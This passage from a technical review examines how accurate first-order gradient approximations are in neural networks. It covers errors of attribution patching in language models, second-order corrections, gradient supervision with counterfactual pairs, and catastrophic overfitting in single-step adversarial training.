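| Greater-Than, random token | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Greater-Than, random token | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |

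Attribution patching was off by 15–22% on name swaps, 42–69% on facts and 7–44% on Greater-Than. The tasks differ as well as the pairs, so these errors can't establish whether the approximation is better for natural, minimal pairs than for random replacements. The Greater-Than prompts also had random replacements, yet two of their four errors are no larger than those on name swaps.

The length of the step doesn't explain the errors by itself either. In a separate test by Zhang and Wang, the typical change in a head's output had a length of 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2, yet the two models have similar errors on name swaps. As with the rescaled inputs discussed earlier, a step's length is informative only relative to the distance over which the function curves noticeably. These comparisons concern how close the paired prompts are to each other. They don't show how errors change near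 a boundary, because none of them sorts the errors by distance from the point where two answers tie.

### Adding the second-order term

The leading term of the remainder is ½·δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang compute this term without forming H. They take the dot product of the gradient with δ, then differentiate the resulting number. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and half its dot product with δ is the term. The calculation takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching.

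The same term gives a warning sign. Their reliability score is its size divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

½·|δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|.

On the circle from the first section, the score is 0.11 (0.04/0.36) for the step from (0.9, 0) to (1.1, 0) and 1 for the step from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0). Adding the second-order term makes both estimates exact because the function is quadratic.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. By these figures, only about 3% of the unflagged components had such errors, so the score is better for ruling out large errors than for confirming them. One success was a head in GPT-2's name-swap circuit that had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect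 by a factor of 4.4. The head's score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

On name swaps in Pythia-410M, the second-order correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to steps that are too long for the Taylor series to be useful. A sigmoid shows how this can happen. It rises by 0.86 between −2 and +4, while the first-order estimate from the gradient at −2 is 0.63. Adding the second-order term of 1.44 brings the estimate to 2.07, because that term extends the steepening at −2 across the whole interval, although the curve later levels off. Splitting the interval into five equal steps and recomputing both terms at each step gives 0.88. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

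The correction also helped on more natural factual pairs, such as one that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. It reduced the error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

The last two columns of the table give reason to doubt the factual results with random tokens. Integrated gradients should give the exact effect with enough steps, but with ten steps they left errors of 32–64%. The five-step correction uses a different numerical rule, yet its errors were within half a percentage point of those in all three models where both are available. If the path were too curved for either method, their errors would probably differ more. On name swaps in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 didn't reduce the error either, which went from 17.3% to 18.5%.

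Both methods seem to have nearly converged, but to something other than the measured effect. Both could have missed a very narrow stretch in which the output jumps, but this would have to happen in several models. Rounding may contribute, since Zhang and Wang computed gradients in 32-bit precision and used mixed precision elsewhere. The gradients and the measured effects might also not refer to exactly the same intervention. If rounding or such a mismatch contributed, part of the reported error is not a Taylor remainder. The better methods removed roughly 4–11 percentage points of error on facts and 4–16 on name swaps. These figures are crude because errors from different sources do not simply add up, but they provide no evidence that the factual pairs were harder to linearise.

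### Curvature at the patch and downstream

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patch, not from the patched component. They compared f″(z), the second derivative of a neuron's activation function at its input z, with the second derivative of the output with respect to z. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. A correction that used ½·f″(z)·δ² produced errors above 750%.

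For the output of an attention head the conclusion must be right, because any non-linearity that affects the estimate comes after that point. For neurons the comparison is less convincing. If y = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dy)·f″(z) + (d²M/dy²)·f′(z)².

The neuron's own curvature enters through the f″(z) term, which is multiplied by dM/dy, the slope of the rest of the network. The failed correction omits dM/dy, so its failure does not show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

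The errors for different types of component suggest that it matters a lot. These are median errors relative to each component's own effect, so they aren't comparable with the errors in the previous table.

| Patched activation | Attribution patching | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
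| Whole residual stream at a position | 42–45% | 14% |

Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect. Only the starting point of the linear approximation changes, yet starting after the activation function reduces the error from about 35% to about 5%. Most of the error for neuron inputs must therefore come from linearising the activation function, and one can avoid it simply by linearising from the neuron's output instead.

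A test on the last layer of Pythia-410M is consistent with this. The error for neuron inputs in that layer was 40.9% when the output was the log-probability of the correct token, which adds the curvature of the softmax, and still 33.3% when the output was the raw logit. Very little of the network comes after these neurons to account for the error.

For attention heads, downstream curvature is the main concern, and the second-order term works well. In a test on Pythia-410M, this term reduced the median error from 4.4% to 1.0%, while Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP* reduced it to 2.9%.

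### Errors that recur

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of attribution patching are systematic, so averaging over many components or prompts removes less of the error than it would if the errors were random. Within one prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

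Zhang and colleagues' method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by the sample's median error. It also replaces the largest estimates with exact measurements. Compared with spending the same computing time only on measuring the components with the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17–26% on Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, because the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B when they calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates.

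One correction for effects averaged over many prompts is to measure each component's typical error on earlier prompts and add it to the later averages. On factual prompts, this removed 75–79% of the error in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On name-related prompts in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the earlier measurements covered mainly prompts on which a component's estimate was large.

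The output in these models was the difference between two logits, so the curvature of the softmax cannot explain the common sign. The network itself must curve in a similar way for many components. A sum of first-order estimates therefore inherits the bias. A gradient estimate can also be wrong by a fairly predictable amount, much as the linear margin estimates in the previous section were consistently too high for one group of image classifiers.

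### The last state before the output

Patching one component at a time tests only part of the difference between two prompts, but the argument for counterfactual pairs requires linearity across the whole difference, including interactions between components. A single patch can capture the whole difference if it is applied to the residual stream after the last layer, at the final token position. The model computes its prediction from this vector, so replacing it with its value on the paired prompt has exactly the same effect on the prediction as replacing the prompt.

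In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call this state the readout. They tested the first-order estimate there on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The output was the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers. They used the midpoint rule from the section on counterfactual pairs and averaged the results over all the pairs in a task. The median error per model was between 0.05% and 3.8%.

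The estimate is so good there because only a final normalisation and a matrix that converts the vector into logits follow the readout. The matrix is linear, and the difference between two logits involves no softmax, so the normalisation causes all of the error in most models. If the two states have the same length and are at an angle φ, the midpoint estimate is 1/cos(φ/2) times the true value, and the estimate from the average of the gradients at the two ends is cos²(φ/2) times the true value. At 20 degrees, the errors are +1.5% and −3.0%.

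According to the earlier Taylor expansions, these two errors should have opposite signs, and the midpoint error should be half as large. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on tasks that include every pair in both directions, so using the gradient at the starting prompt amounts to averaging over both ends. The errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 combinations of task and model. The median ratio was −0.52, close to the −0.51 that the formulas give for 20 degrees. The remaining error therefore behaves like the next term of a Taylor series.

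These results cover the whole difference between the prompts, which is more than the argument for counterfactual pairs needs. But both ways of computing the estimate cancel the second-order term, so the results don't show how well the gradient at one prompt predicts the change for a single pair.

The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its logits through a function that limits their size. This non-linearity after the readout makes the estimate less accurate. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded this model from the 882 cases after seeing its results.

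Activations further from the output pass through more nonlinear layers, which can make a first-order approximation less accurate. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang's estimate of how fast the Hessian changes along a step fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, although Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend. Tanyel and Ayvaz also used gradients to predict the largest effect that patching a single direction of an activation could have, then trained directions to have large effects. At the readout, no trained direction significantly exceeded the prediction in models without capped logits. Inside the six smallest models, trained directions exceeded it at 4,894 sites, mostly by changing how much later heads attended to the patched position.

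## Training methods that rely on local linearity

Explanation methods and attacks apply a first-order approximation to a network that is already trained. When a training method uses one, the network's weights change in response to it. These changes can make the approximation more accurate, but they can also lower the training loss by making it inaccurate.

### Gradient supervision on four tasks

Teney and colleagues tested gradient supervision on four tasks. This extra loss turns the input gradient towards the difference between the two members of a pair. To separate its effect from that of the additional data, they compared it with training on the same edited examples without the extra loss. As a control, they also applied the loss to randomly chosen pairs.

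The table covers three of the tasks. IMDb contains film reviews. SNLI is a natural language inference dataset, and MultiNLI is a more varied one that the models never trained on. COCO contains everyday photographs, and the network has to list the objects in each. The text results are accuracies, and the COCO results are mean average precision, a ranking score out of 100.

| Test set | Originals only | Originals and edits | With gradient supervision | With random pairs |
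|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, originals | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| IMDb, edits | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| SNLI, originals | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| SNLI, edits | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |
| COCO, originals | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| COCO, edits | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| COCO, unseen combinations of objects | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |

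Gradient supervision improved every result, by 0.8 to 5.3 points over training on the same data without it. It added comparatively little where the edits helped a lot. On edited IMDb reviews, the edits raised accuracy by 33.4 points and gradient supervision raised it by another 2.5, or 12 of the 488 reviews. The largest gains came on language inference, but training on the edits had made those models worse, so the gain over training on the originals alone was only 0.8 to 2.4 points. The models were also weak, considering that guessing among the three answers gives about 33%.

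With random pairs, the gain on COCO disappeared and accuracy on IMDb fell to about chance. On language inference, however, random pairs did better than no gradient loss, and on MultiNLI they produced 3.3 of the 4.4 points gained with real pairs. Much of the MultiNLI gain may therefore come from constraining the gradient, regardless of direction.

The weight on the loss helps explain why the damage was so much worse on IMDb. It was 20 there and only 0.01 on SNLI. The sentiment model is also linear in its averaged word vector, so it has the same gradient w everywhere. If u₁, …, u_N are the difference vectors scaled to length 1, and the word vectors stay fixed, the loss is smallest when

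w ∝ u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N.

Words that the editor left unchanged cancel out of the difference between the original and edited reviews, so the sum over real pairs collects the changes that flipped the label. If random pairs ignore the labels, their differences point in unrelated directions and the sum is mostly noise. Random pairs with opposite labels, each directed from the negative review to the positive one, would sum to roughly the difference between the class averages, which is a usable classifier. The collapse on IMDb therefore suggests that the random pairs ignored the labels. It shows that wrong directions do harm, but not that the two reviews in a pair must be close together.

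The fourth task, visual question answering, gave mixed results. Added to a strong baseline, gradient supervision raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%, but random or constant answers to these questions can score above 62%, according to the paper's supplement. On "other" questions, accuracy went from 46.0% to 45.9%. With a weaker baseline trained only on "other" questions, the edited examples raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, and gradient supervision then lowered it to 44.7%. The edited examples are made by masking parts of an image, which is a large step, so the Taylor argument is weakest for this task. That could explain the mixed results, but the results don't establish it.

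The COCO experiments are the best evidence that the loss can help a non-linear network, because that classifier has three ReLU layers and the random pairs gave no gain. However, the loss does not depend on the gradient's length, so a gradient that predicts a tenth of the true change in output, or ten times as much, gets the same score. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their text experiments used simple models and little data, and leave large language models to future work.

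### Constraining only the slope along the pair

Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Gradient Alignment*, re-tested gradient supervision against a less demanding loss. They take the slope of the correct class's logit along the direction from an example to its counterfactual,

d = ∇f_y(x)·u,

where u is the difference vector scaled to length 1. The slope should be negative, because the network should become less confident in the original label on the way to the counterfactual. One version of their loss, max(0, d), stops penalising the network as soon as the slope is negative. Another, log(1 + e^(10d)), also rewards steeper falls. Neither restricts the gradient at right angles to u.

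The first experiments used small two-dimensional problems, with six training points for each of the first three problems and 60 for the clusters problem. The network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The ranges below cover three settings of the weight on the extra loss.

| Problem | Ordinary training | Gradient supervision | max(0, d) | log(1 + e^(10d)) | Ordinary, twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
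| Concentric circles | 87.8% | 74.2–74.7% | 85.4–90.2% | 82.1–90.2% | 100% |
| XOR | 99.1% | 99.7–99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5–99.7% | 100% |
| Two moons | 77.3% | 80.4–85.7% | 78.8–79.8% | 84.6–86.3% | 86.6% |
| Nine clusters | 84.8% | 85.1–85.8% | 87.0–88.6% | 88.9–89.3% | 85.8% |

Gradient supervision helped on three problems but lowered the result on the circles by 13 points. This drop is surprising because the shortest path from one circle to the other runs along a radius, as does the gradient of a natural classifier such as the circle function used throughout. Aligning the gradient with that path should therefore have done no harm. With only six training examples, a network can have the right gradient at each example and the wrong shape between them, but the same is true with the slope losses, which caused no such drop, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

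On text, the ranking of the methods depended on the task. With 500 IMDb reviews, ordinary training reached 75.4%, gradient supervision 75.8% and the smooth slope loss 67.6%. With 500 news articles to sort into four topics, ordinary training reached 69.1%, gradient supervision 70.3–71.0% and the slope loss 75.3–77.8%. The ranges reflect differences in the language model and prompting method used to produce the counterfactuals.

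The near-tie on IMDb is not strong evidence against the original result, because Erskine and colleagues weighted the classification and gradient losses equally, whereas Teney and colleagues found a weight of 20 best. Their sentiment model is also linear in its averaged word vector, so neither IMDb experiment tests a Taylor approximation.

When Erskine and colleagues removed half of the pairs, gradient supervision fell to 53.9% on IMDb and below 30% on the news articles. Training without any pairs gave 75.4% and 69.1%, so missing information can't explain the drop. A fault in how the training handled examples without a pair seems more likely. For instance, if the code recorded a missing pair as a zero vector, the cosine would be undefined, while the slope d would be zero. The slope loss's score fell by less than a point in the same test.

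### One pair leaves most of the gradient free

The slope loss is closer to what the Taylor argument supports. Suppose the output has to change by Δ over a difference vector δ, and the first-order approximation is accurate. The gradient then has to satisfy g·δ = Δ, which is a single equation however many coordinates the input has. Its solutions are

g = (Δ/‖δ‖²)·δ + v,

where v is any vector at right angles to δ. For an image represented by 2,048 features, v can vary in 2,047 dimensions.

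For example, let δ = (1, 0) and suppose the logit must rise by 8. The gradients (8, 0), (8, 6) and (8, −20) all predict this rise, but their gradient supervision losses are 0, 0.20 and 0.63, so alignment isn't necessary for the right change. It isn't sufficient either, because the gradient (0.01, 0) also has a loss of 0 but predicts a rise of only 0.01. Together with a classification loss that ensures the change is large enough, alignment favours the shortest suitable gradient, which has no component perpendicular to the edit. Whether that is desirable depends on the edit and can't be determined from Taylor's theorem.

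Joshi and He describe a model in which aligning the gradient with the edit that changes an example's class is exactly right. The reliable features are normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same spread in every direction. The ideal edit moves an example by 2μ, from one class average to the other. The best linear classifier has weights parallel to μ, so its gradient is parallel to the ideal edit.

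The edit direction is the wrong target for the gradient if some features are noisier than others. Suppose two features both average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but one has variance 1 and the other has variance 9. The best weights are proportional to (1, 1/9) because the noisier feature is less reliable, while the edit points along (1, 1). The angle between them is 39 degrees, so the best classifier has a gradient supervision loss of 0.22.

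Edits that cover only some of the relevant features also give a poor target. Joshi and He trained models on edited pairs and compared them with models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On MultiNLI, BERT was about as accurate with the pairs (60.2%) as with ordinary examples (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, was less accurate with the pairs (70.0% against 73.8%). The pairs helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400, which supports the view that limited coverage is the problem.

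Training on narrow edits sometimes helps. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits that swap individual words improved accuracy by 1.7 to 11.8 points on all five kinds of edit tested.

Editors' habits also strengthened the correlation between negation words and contradictions in the edited SNLI data. On a test that adds an irrelevant negation, models trained on the pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary examples. Gradient supervision would probably reinforce a model's reliance on this correlation, because many difference vectors would point towards the word "not". Joshi and He suggest limiting a model's reliance on the edited features, which is nearly the opposite of what gradient supervision does.

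Language models can now write many more edits. Bae and colleagues use these models partly to get a wider range of sentence patterns. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on machine-written counterfactuals generally improved accuracy on human-written ones across all the languages tested in SIB200, a multilingual topic dataset. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead searches for counterfactuals by gradient descent while the network is training, each time targeting a random class other than the network's current prediction. When the search succeeds, the original and its counterfactual are on opposite sides of the model's own boundary, which human edits don't guarantee.

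The earlier *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalises the gradient only on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. It leaves the gradient on relevant features unconstrained because nobody knows how large it should be, and far from the boundary it may rightly be small. In one test, a grey patch in the corner of each digit image revealed the correct digit during training but was random during testing. Test accuracy fell from 96% to 55%, and penalising the gradient on the patches solved the problem. Gradient supervision ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't have to specify a size, but it still has to specify a direction for the relevant features.

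Pairs of inputs can also guide training without linearisation. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs with the same label that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a digit or the background behind a bird. It runs the network on both inputs and penalises differences in how the network's internal features contribute to each class. This comparison has no Taylor remainder because it uses the network's actual values for both inputs.

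### Training a network to be more linear

When a method needs a good first-order approximation, the network can be trained to have one. The main research on this comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to raise its loss, with each pixel changed by at most ε. The usual multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), makes training slow because it takes several gradient steps, returning to the permitted range after each one.

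Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure non-linearity by the largest Taylor remainder of the loss ℓ within the permitted range:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The paper trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (eight brightness levels) and different numbers of attack steps. Training on poor attacks, with one or two steps, left the loss extremely non-linear around the images (γ was about 10), and accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. Training on better attacks, with four or more steps, made the loss nearly linear (γ was about 0.1) and raised that accuracy to about 46%.

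The definition of γ leads directly to a bound:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

If both terms on the right are small, no permitted change can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues therefore add both to the training loss, using a short search to find the δ at which the linear estimate is worst. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, two search steps gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The method did less well at ε = 16/255, where linearity must hold over longer distances. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training, and accuracy under attack was about 6% for both.

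However, a network's loss can also become more linear because the network becomes less sensitive to its input. Cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logit is perfectly linear. Starting from a two-class tie, lowering the correct logit by 1 leaves a first-order remainder of 0.12 in the loss, and lowering it by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.33. Penalising γ therefore discourages any large change in the logit. Qin and colleagues also prove that if a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate, a small γ limits the first-order change δ·∇ℓ, unless the correct class has a very low probability.

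A network should be insensitive to changes within the range of an attack, where the label should stay the same, but not to the change between the members of a counterfactual pair, whose labels differ. A network trained this way may be easy to linearise around each image and still change abruptly between the two. Gradient supervision would need the first-order Taylor remainder to be small along the line between the members. A penalty on that remainder would have to be measured on the logit, so that it doesn't discourage the change itself.

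Some newer methods penalise sensitivity directly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) adds the squared difference between the logits of the original and altered images to the training loss. When Pan measured the difference from the attack's random starting point instead of the original image, the network could reduce the penalty by flattening the particular gradient that the attack uses, and it lost robustness.

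### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it uses the single-step fast gradient sign method. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained an 18-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For about 22 passes through the data, the single-step attack was almost as effective as a multi-step attack. Then, in what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one pass, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

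The same paper measures local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradients at nearby points became almost perpendicular. The earlier theorems on random networks left open whether training preserves the networks' near-linearity, and in this case it did not. Alignment was 0.85 before training, and the paper proves that it is at least 0.5 in wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights.

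Single-step adversarial training can make a network less linear. The training loss depends on the image that the single step produces, so training can lower the loss by bending the function until that image no longer fools the network. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) shows the result by attacking a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes. The network, trained with ε = 8/255, resisted steps of 6/255 well but was far more vulnerable to steps of 2/255. The loss had a peak between the original image and the point where the training attack usually landed.

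A very small network can collapse in this way too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, and after its collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Most of that filter's ReLU units were off for a clean image, but a little noise turned nearly half of them on. If 5% of the units are on before the noise and an independent 50% after it, and all have equal weight, the cosine between the gradients before and after the noise is 0.025/√(0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.16. Removing the filter raised the network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

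Shorter steps help, as the Taylor bound would suggest. Earlier work had added a random starting point to the single-step attack and credited the variety of altered images for the improvement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the random start also makes the average change shorter. Reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under the multi-step attack, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step gave 36.35%. (All three figures come from stopping training before any collapse.)

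Teymourian and colleagues nevertheless blame the lack of variety in the size and direction of the steps. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that multi-step training works equally well when every altered pixel must change by exactly ε, which shows that variety is unnecessary if the attack is accurate. A single-step attack cannot correct itself once the loss curves, so varying its length could still help by making its endpoint harder to predict.

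Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse at every ε they tried, up to 32/255, by adding one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This made training about three times slower because the added term, like gradient supervision, requires differentiating a gradient. On ImageNet, single-step training with ε of 2/255 or 4/255 never collapsed, even without the added term.

Teymourian and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. Single-step training already computes the gradient at the start of the step, and it can obtain the gradient at the end almost for free when it updates the weights. For a short step of size α in direction v, the cosine between the two satisfies

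1 − cos ≈ ½·α²·‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖.

Here g is the gradient, H is the Hessian of the loss and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. This is the curvature relative to the gradient that governs the Taylor error, but without the part of h along the gradient. A function such as σ(w·x), whose gradient changes in length but not direction, has a cosine of 1 no matter how inaccurate its linear estimates are. In one training run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under the two attacks visibly separated.

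The training method also compares the slope of the loss along the step at its start and end, which detects curvature in that direction. If the slope falls to a fraction v of its starting value over a step of length α₀, a quadratic function would peak at α₀/(1 − v). With v = 0.6, the peak is at 2.5 times the step length. The method uses a running average of v to limit the length of later steps, so they become shorter when the loss curves more. The paper reports that this consistently prevented the collapse.

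Pan found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the network back to its earlier, more linear state. To remedy this, Pan resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops. This worked in every run when combined with the penalty on logit differences, but not with plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

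Images whose correct logit was only slightly higher than the other logits tended to lose their robustness first. A small change in the logits is enough to misclassify such an image, so it would fail first even if the curvature grew equally everywhere. The order of failures therefore doesn't show that the network became non-linear near its boundary before it did elsewhere.

Gradient supervision has a similar weakness, because it constrains the gradient at the two members of a pair but not the function between them. A ReLU network could have the right gradient in a small region around each member and bend sharply in the middle. Gradient supervision encourages this bending less than single-step adversarial training does, where the gradient determines the point at which the network is trained. The members of a counterfactual pair are fixed, so bending the function between them doesn't lower the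 loss at either one. Comparing ∇f(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) with the actual change f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ) on held-out pairs would reveal such bending, but Teney and colleagues evaluate their networks only by how well they classify.
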